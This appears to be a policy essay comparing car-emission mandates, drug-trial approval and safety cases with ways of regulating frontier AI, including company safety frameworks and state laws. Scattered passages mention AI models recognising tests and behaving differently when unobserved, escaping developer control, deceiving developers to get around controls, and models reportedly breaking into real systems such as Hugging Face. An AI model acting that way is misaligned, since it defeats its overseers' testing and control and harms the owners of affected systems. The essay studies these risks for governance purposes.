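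The board dropped the 1998 and 2001 targets in 1996, in return for promises to put a few thousand electric cars on the road. It later let very clean petrol cars and hybrids count towards the 10%. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002, and the board rewrote it the next year. Plug-in cars did not pass 10% of California's new-car sales until 2021.

Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the 1990 mandate overreach and says it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but not much new vehicle development. But Lee and colleagues credit it with prompting work on electric cars and speeding up the development of very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Hart is right about the original targets. However, the board kept the programme going, and later versions let companies that sold more electric cars than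 required sell credits to companies that sold too few. Tesla's first quarterly profit, $11 million in early 2013, depended on $68 million from those credits. Batteries also became much cheaper for reasons that had little to do with California, including demand from phone makers and subsidies in China.

A 2022 version of the rule would require all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. California needs a federal waiver to enforce it. In June 2025, President Trump signed a congressional resolution cancelling that waiver, and California and ten other states sued the same day. Twelve presidential and congressional elections took place between the original 2003 deadline and 2026, and a company that expected one of them to bring relief from the rule had a reason to wait.

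### Truck brakes that failed in use

NHTSA had the opposite trouble with heavy trucks, because its rule got a new device onto the road before the device was reliable.

In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet on a dry road, without locking their wheels for more than a moment. The proposal didn't name any equipment, but in practice manufacturers had to fit much stronger front brakes and an antilock device, a small computer that eases the brake when a wheel starts to lock. The agency lengthened the distance four times, eventually to 293 feet, and postponed the starting date from 1972 to March 1975.

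Some trucks met the standard easily in tests, but mass-produced antilock devices often failed. When the haulage company Consolidated Freightways checked its new trailers, 65% of the devices were malfunctioning, and a later survey found 48%. General Motors found 59% not working in its own check. The samples were small, but the failures were dangerous, because a truck with powerful front brakes and no working antilock device could swerve or jackknife. Some drivers disconnected the warning lights, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices on its new buses as soon as they arrived.

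In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit struck down NHTSA's required stopping distances from 60 miles per hour. The court accepted that trucks needed better brakes. But NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the first year of the rule, and the court held that the agency had to make sure its rules didn't make the roads more dangerous. NHTSA required antilock brakes on new truck tractors again from 1997, after monitoring 200 of them in ordinary service.

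### Whether forcing could work for AI safeguards

Hart lists twelve conditions that make companies more likely to respond to a rule by innovating, but says no combination of them guarantees it. The car and truck cases suggest that five things matter most: a target inspectors can measure, a plausible technical route, rival suppliers, a penalty companies expect to be enforced, and harm the public can tolerate while it waits. AI safeguards against misuse, such as output filters, do better on most of these than AI alignment, the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend.

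Carmakers argued about how to test an old car, but everybody agreed on what a gram of carbon monoxide was. A misuse target could be nearly as clear. Anthropic's 2025 filter let through 4.4% of automated attacks, so a rule could require a tenth of that, 0.44%, by a certain date. An examiner who saw no failures in about 680 independent attempts could be 95% confident that a model had met the target, at least against attacks of that kind. Alignment has no such unit, though an examiner could count how often a model lies or breaks rules in a set of tests. A company under pressure to lower that count might train the model to recognise the tests, and a 90% reduction could then be weak evidence that the model behaves better outside them.

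Among technical safeguards, misuse filters are rather like Houdry's converter, since they already work to some extent and engineers can see ways to improve them. Chemical companies were in a similar position when governments restricted the gases that damage the ozone layer, because they could see substitutes within reach. Filters still do little for downloadable models. Alignment is closer to the electric car in 1990. Developers can train away particular kinds of bad behaviour, but nobody has shown a method for controlling a system much more capable than its overseers, whereas EPA had one car that met the limits in 1972.

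Rival suppliers such as Engelhard and Corning helped EPA. They stood to make money from converters, so they had every reason to prove the carmakers wrong. EPA subpoenaed catalyst and reactor manufacturers and got results from 116 of their test vehicles. These results were especially useful because a 1969 court settlement barred carmakers from sharing their emissions research, which left what Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls an information vacuum. Independent firms can likewise build and sell filters and monitoring software for AI, but they can't easily sell alignment as an add-on, because it depends on how the developer trains the model. A legislator could partly make up for that by giving outside researchers access to the models and paying them to work on alignment.

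A penalty may be easier to make believable for AI than it was for cars. A carmaker whose 1975 models all failed would have had nothing to sell, and everybody knew the government would give way. An AI developer that couldn't release its next model could keep selling the current one. The threat would be weaker if every American developer failed at once while Chinese companies kept going, since Congress would then face the kind of pressure that Muskie expected. A late relaxation would also repeat Ford's problem, because a developer that had paid for the extra computation needed to filter use would be at a disadvantage if the government then excused everyone else. In the early 1970s Chrysler spent only 10 to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford did, and some people suspected it of stalling.

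The fifth condition is the hardest for AI to meet. The D.C. Circuit could allow an extra year of dirty exhaust because the added harm was small. An extra year of weak protection against ordinary online fraud might be tolerable too. But an extra year in which a model could help a terrorist build a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control, might not be, and the harm could be impossible to undo. In those cases a deadline is the wrong trigger. A legislator could instead forbid companies to develop or release a model above a stated level of capability until they had the safeguard, so that a late safeguard would delay the model. AI companies first tried this kind of conditional prohibition on themselves.

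### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of the safety frameworks that some state laws now require. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, though Anthropic had not yet worked out what the higher levels would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy was in effect a technology-forcing rule that Anthropic imposed on itself, and the pause was the penalty for failing to develop the safeguards in time.

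The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of the reports. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

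Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. For example, protecting a model against the most capable foreign intelligence services would probably need a government's help.

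Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the policy had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That exception was the flaw in the original promise as a forcing rule, because it let Anthropic excuse itself. A carmaker that wanted more time in 1972 had to persuade EPA that it deserved it, at a public hearing and subject to court review.

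Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* that he understood the decision but worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment as one reason. A law that made every developer pause at the same level would weaken the complaint about competition, and Anthropic now recommends that governments and the industry work towards roughly that. The complaint about testing would remain, because the law would also need a threshold that an examiner could recognise. Anthropic lists four more revisions to the policy between April and July 2026.

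### OpenAI and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI made a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. The framework said that OpenAI would halt further development at that level until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

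OpenAI has since given that rating to GPT-6 Astra. People outside the company were using the model by autumn 2026, and in mid-November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same rating. On 1 December AISI reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said this supported the rating. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the test did not measure what an ordinary customer could do.

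Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could continue only if it had already specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. That may well be a reasonable judgement about these models, since filtering requests and restricting access to the most dangerous features can make an attack much harder. But OpenAI wrote the standard, rated the model and decided whether its own safeguards were enough. The framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In 1970 Congress also let carmakers ask for more time, but it made them apply to somebody else and limited any extension to a year.

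## Approval on experimental evidence, as for new drugs

In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the results of experiments on people and concluded that the drug is safe and works. The company cannot make that judgment itself, as OpenAI did with its own product. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for a similar system for AI, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several similar proposals.

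### From the 1938 Act to the 1962 amendments

In 1937 S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for licensing AI. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that most of the disputes over the bill had already been settled and that the deaths hastened its passage.

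The 1938 Act made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries from 1957, caused more than 10,000 children to be born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never let the drug onto the US market. Congress responded in 1962 by ending approval by default and requiring companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The law defined this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

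Thalidomide was a safety disaster, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law, so it was an odd reason to demand proof of effectiveness. That demand came from hearings Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959, partly about companies charging high prices for drugs that did little, and the scandal gave him the votes. He seems to have been right about the drugs, because when the FDA reviewed those it had let through between 1938 and 1962, it found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

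Congress did not say what made an investigation adequate. The FDA did so later in a regulation, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, which describes the required features as ones that scientists had developed "over a period of years". Congress could write the standard in 1962 because medical researchers already broadly agreed on what made a good experiment.

### The trial phases

A company tests a new drug on more people at each stage, provided the previous results were good enough.

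| Stage | Typical participants | What the company wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Animals and cells | Whether the drug is obviously poisonous |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | Which doses people can tolerate |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether there are signs of benefit, and common side effects |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether patients do better than a comparison group |
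| Phase IV | Often thousands of patients, after approval | Rare or slow side effects |

The company must send its plans and animal results to the FDA before Phase I, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. After Phase III the company submits all its results, and reviewers usually take six to ten months to decide.

### Why a trial can work without a theory of the drug

The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and psychiatrists still disagree about how it works. But they could show that it worked by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not.

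The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike at the start. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it to the healthiest patients, who would have done better anyway. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance, so older patients, heavy smokers and people with a gene nobody has discovered are all equally likely to end up in either group. Researchers therefore don't need a list of everything that affects the disease. Ideally neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, so that their hopes don't influence the results.

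Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients who take a drug die, compared with 100 of 1,000 who take a placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap that large in its favour less than 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the drug works in the body.

By convention, a trial counts as a success if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing so well. Because the 1962 law said "investigations", in the plural, the FDA normally asked for two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both with a probability of

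0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

That figure is the chance that a useless drug gets approved. It differs from the chance that an approved drug is useless, which depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. The table assumes that companies test 1,000 drugs and that a drug that works has a 90% chance of passing each trial.

| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 | Share of approved drugs that are useless, after one trial | After two trials |
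|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 73% | 7% |

Requiring two trials also means rejecting more drugs that work, since such a drug has a 90% chance of passing one trial but an 81% chance of passing two.

The FDA is now abandoning its usual practice of requiring two trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts, would normally be enough. Makary ran the agency at the time, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. They argue that the old rule suited a time when biologists understood less, and that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials objected to how the agency developed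 and announced the policy. In its June draft guidance, the agency acknowledges the problem shown in the bottom row of the table. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the 2.5% threshold may be too weak when a drug was unlikely to work in the first place.

The new policy may be reasonable for drugs, but it accepts knowledge of how a drug works in place of some experimental evidence. An AI regulator would know much less about how an AI system works, so the older rule is the better one for AI regulation to follow.

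The 1-in-1,600 figure also holds only if the company reports every trial. If it ran ten trials of a useless drug and submitted the best two, the chance that both were successes would be about 2.5%, the same as for a single trial reported honestly. The FDA can usually prevent this because companies must notify it before testing a new drug on Americans, but an AI developer can test a model a thousand times in private.

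### CAST and the danger of surrogate measures

Randomisation cannot help if the trial measures the wrong outcome. Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppress the extra beats. Many doctors prescribed them because they believed that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

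The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested that belief. Researchers first confirmed that one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in each patient. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to take the drug and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo, so the drugs had increased deaths even though they improved the surrogate measure.

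Some surrogate measures do predict whether a drug will save lives. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Deaths from the disease then fell sharply. But regulators had to count deaths to be confident that the surrogate was reliable for imatinib and misleading for flecainide.

Since 1992 the FDA has given "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff found in 2024 that, of 46 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, 20 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so in some cases it accepted a surrogate a second time.

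Companies are also slow to finish follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. A dying patient may reasonably accept a drug on weaker evidence, but the promise of better evidence later is worth little unless somebody enforces it.

### Safety problems found after approval

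Even a good Phase III trial is too small to find rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, that reaction could still affect one patient in 1,000. The same statistical limit applies to AI tests that find no failures.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They reported in 2017 that 71 of them (32%) later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety alert. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Although only three products were withdrawn, the FDA often learned something important about a drug only once large numbers of people were taking it.

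### The cost of keeping useful drugs off the market

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced about 40 new compounds a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated from earlier trends that the number would have stayed around 40 without the law. He also reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have noticed and stopped prescribing them. Sales figures showed little sign of this, so he concluded that the law was keeping out good drugs along with bad ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on everything Americans spent on medicines.

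Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas allowed for this by comparing the United States with Britain, and still found that American regulation had made new drugs much more expensive to develop. So Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs. His evidence about quality is weaker, because a doctor can't easily tell from her own patients whether a drug works. Doctors had kept prescribing the products that the FDA's review found ineffective, and before CAST they had prescribed flecainide in good faith.

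Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that a 1992 law, which let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. However, Downing's team found more safety events among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline.

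Drug regulators have an incentive to be too slow, because newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug more easily than the people who died waiting for a good one. A regulator that licensed AI would have the same incentive, since people might never know if it held back a model that would have helped researchers cure a disease.

### What drug trials need, and whether frontier AI has it

Drug trials work as well as they do because the product stays the same, each patient's result depends little on the others', any harm is limited to the participants, and outcomes appear soon enough to be counted. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

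A tablet from the pharmacy contains the same molecule as a tablet in the trial, and a developer can likewise freeze a model so that every copy is exact. But customers connect models to tools and other software, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that these additions, or a little extra training, can change the risk. Massengill made a similar change in 1937, when it sold a familiar drug in a new liquid. The FDA now reviews new formulations before companies can sell them. An AI regulator that reviewed every new combination of model and software would receive far more applications than it could handle.

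If a drug damages one patient's liver, the other patients' livers are unaffected, so 3,000 patients provide 3,000 nearly independent results. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a request that gets past the safeguards on one copy will probably work on the others. A model may also harm people who never used it, such as the owners of a network it breaks into. Some drugs can also harm people who never took them. Heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anybody, and an ordinary trial doesn't measure that.

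Drug trials can go badly wrong without becoming catastrophes. In 2006 six healthy men in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412 and suffered organ failure. All six survived, and the trial stopped. AI tests have already harmed outsiders, as when Claude models broke into real systems in 2026. A model that escaped from a test could keep causing harm after the developer cancelled the experiment.

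The last difficulty is that some harms take a long time to appear. Deaths in CAST showed up within months, but doctors began giving pregnant women the hormone DES in the 1940s, and researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in their daughters until 1971. The worst AI harms may also be rare or slow to appear. Developers now replace their best models within months, while the first safety events in Downing's study took a median of more than four years to appear.

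Researchers can still run controlled trials on some AI questions, including whether a model helps a beginner to make a biological weapon. They can't let anyone carry out an attack, so they measure a surrogate outcome, and the result can depend on which one they choose. In 2025 Anthropic asked people without expert training to write plans for acquiring such a weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices did harmless laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regulator that judged models by written plans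 might have refused a permit that the laboratory results would have supported. Both trials used models that are now old, so neither establishes how much help a beginner would get today.

### Carpenter and Ezell's case for going slowly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto over what the company does next. They think this combination makes drug regulation effective. A company that needs approval has a reason to test thoroughly and in the way the regulator wants. It also wants to keep the regulator's trust, because much of its future profit depends on drugs it has yet to submit.

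Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to copying drug approval for AI. A regulator might not be able to enforce testing rules or limits on development, particularly if many small laboratories could build powerful models or the work moved abroad. AI also lacks the large samples and well-defined harms that drug reviewers rely on. Reviewers know to look for liver damage, for example, and have decades of data on how often drugs cause it. AI testers mostly look for the dangers they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the tests that regulators ran on housing finance companies before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

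Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. They would start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learn from them while researchers improve the tests. Drug law developed this way. It began in 1906 with a law that let officials act against a bad product only after it was on sale, and it took 56 years and two disasters to reach its modern form. Carpenter and Ezell admit that, under their plan, the worst harm might happen while the regulator is still learning.

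### The aircraft model in "Certified Safe"

Salvador thinks Congress could build an approval system sooner by borrowing mainly from aircraft certification. His proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires permission both before training and before use.

To get permission to train, a company would describe the model, the training schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It would also predict how capable the model would be at several points during training. If the model turned out much more capable than predicted, the regulator could stop the run. Meanwhile the regulator would draw up a list of requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to prove that the model meets each one. The regulator would repeat a sample of the experiments without telling the company which ones it had chosen.

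Writing the list of safety requirements is the hard part. Aviation officials can require a twin-engined airliner to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off, because engineers know why that matters and how to measure it. They added 32 special conditions just for the Airbus A380. Salvador doesn't offer an equivalent list for AI, and he rates both writing one and proving compliance with it as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval won't work without much more research. He supports the aviation approach by citing the excellent safety record of American airlines, but that record excludes the 346 people who died in two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which American officials had certified.

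His plan is better than drug approval at catching danger early, but it depends more on theory. A drug trial can show that patients live longer even if nobody knows why, whereas an aircraft certificate is only as reliable as the engineers' understanding of what makes an aircraft crash. Nobody yet understands AI models that well.

### Danger before release

A failed drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but Carpenter and Ezell note that somebody could steal and use an unreleased AI model. They ask whether regulators should have to approve large training runs or data centres as well as products. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) study a system with separate permissions for training a model, publishing its weights and letting customers use it online. They think American courts would probably allow this, but worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

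Drug law requires a form of permission before the first human trial, and by then the FDA has animal results for the drug itself. A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have no model to test, only the company's forecast and evidence from smaller models. Developers can forecast a model's general performance fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear.

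Once training ends, the company could use the model for its own research before anybody had approved it. Salvador rates secret internal use as another deep challenge. Inspectors can look for large training runs by tracking chips and electricity, but a few hundred engineers using a model inside their own company are much harder to notice. He suggests protecting and rewarding employees who report secret use.

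A regulator could copy the phases of drug trials by increasing a model's access in steps, from an isolated machine to a few employees, then a small group of customers, and finally the public. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 followed the later steps. Staged access would limit the damage from many ordinary faults. But a model that detects a restricted test may behave differently once it has wider access, whereas a drug acts on the body in the same way in every phase.

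## Rules that require developers to plan and argue for safety

A regulator who can't name the right safeguard, measure the result or rely on a trial can still require a company to work out what might go wrong and write down what it will do about it. This is the management-based rule that Coglianese and Lazer described. The regulator can go further and require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator can also have an outsider check the plan or the safety case.

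Chemical plants have worked this way for decades. Section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to analyse how an accident could happen and plan for it. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) groups this law with Responsible Care, a trade association's programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell neighbours about the dangers. The programme doesn't prescribe specific equipment or a level of performance.

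### Fourteen states that made factories plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals for reducing the risk. Massachusetts, for example, required a plan but let the factory decide whether to carry it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used these laws to test the approach on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Toxic releases were falling in many places anyway, so she compared the change at plants covered by a planning law with the change elsewhere. Suppose both groups started at 100 tonnes, and releases fell to 70 tonnes without a law and 49 tonnes with one. She would attribute to the law only the drop from 70 to 49 tonnes, which is 30%.

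Bennear found larger falls at the covered plants, which were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese later put her estimate at roughly 30% and noted that the effect faded after about six years.

The plants reported these figures themselves, so a law that makes managers study their chemicals could change what they report as well as what they release. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later study, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. States that passed planning laws may also have been pressuring factories in other ways.

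Even if the whole effect was real, factories had an advantage that AI developers lack. Chemicals cost money, so managers who looked for waste often found savings. A developer that looks for dangers in its model is more likely to find a reason to delay the launch. Voluntary planning has a worse record than the state laws. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which then had little power to punish them, were improving more slowly than other chemical companies.

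### A safety case for Claude Opus 4.6

Britain has required a safety case for each offshore oil installation since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to persuade the regulator that the installation is safe, and the regulator can reject a bad argument without knowing how to design a better platform.

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, about the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 could do scientific research and development without people and so speed up work on something catastrophic. The table is based on the account in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

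| Part of the case | What Anthropic argued | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low | The failure of any step below |
| Argument, first step | The danger is low as long as the model can't fully automate research | A model that greatly speeds up research while people still direct it |
| Argument, second step | AI research is an early proxy for other fields | A model that can automate research in biology before it can automate AI research |
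| Evidence | A survey of 16 staff found that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher | Staff who misjudge the model, or feel pushed towards an answer |

Anthropic relied on a survey because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. METR found significant problems with both steps of the argument and with the survey. On the most important question, the lowest available answer was that the model was unlikely (below a 50% chance) to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as those who put it at zero.

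Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had lowered their estimates on reflection, but one never answered the question directly. METR thought that following up only the alarming answers could bias the result. Staff also knew from the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out.

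METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR also could not verify everything. It saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, and it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research would be automated before work on weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

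METR could find these faults without knowing how to make a model safe, because it only had to notice that an answer meaning "below 50%" can't support a claim of "very low".

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In the *Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, he concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The design had put fuel close to the duct for decades.

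BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to find the flaw, but the people writing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. When BAE presented its part as finished, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, although the fleet had been having about 40 a year, according to the air force's own inquiry.

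The technology company QinetiQ was supposed to act as an independent adviser, but it approved BAE's work without properly reading the reports.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite this mistake, because a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases". An AI regulator could also make the company pay someone to attack the argument, and require a list of what would undermine each step.

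AI developers could easily repeat the Nimrod team's reasoning with a much shorter safety record. A few uneventful months on the market provide decent evidence about the safety of Opus 4.6, but little evidence about the safety of a more capable successor.

### What the laws leave to the developer

California's SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten topics, including the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer sets the capability thresholds, chooses the safeguards and decides how much to involve outside assessors. A California State Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version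 and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer can't violate its framework while it is in effect or make materially misleading statements about following it, although the law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large.

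New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) praised the bill for these requirements. The governor then negotiated changes, and a summary of the final version by the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions no such restriction on release. The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same framework language as SB 53 but is stricter in other ways. It sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates a state office that can write regulations, including extra reporting requirements.

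The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Its drafters describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a tool that developers can use to comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Its safety chapter requires more than the American laws do. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and must add safeguards and reassess if they find the risk unacceptable. They must also estimate when a future model will exceed the highest level of risk that their models have reached so far, and give the EU's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of completing it.

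The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, though it has to justify its criteria. The AI Office has some room to disagree, since following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

### SB 53 in its first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. Under such a law the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see such a law as a way out of this dilemma because it is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. A year after SB 53 passed, they think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate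 models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

SB 53 relies on developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. In February, weeks after the law took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it apparently without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

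A prosecutor enforcing a developer's safety framework has to interpret a text that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer because the insurer drafted it. A legislature could tell courts to read safety frameworks the same way.

SB 53's provisions for checking on developers failed in the summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local (2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows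 a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Often a company could establish all that only by investigating, so the state would not be entitled to a report until an investigation had shown that the incident qualified.

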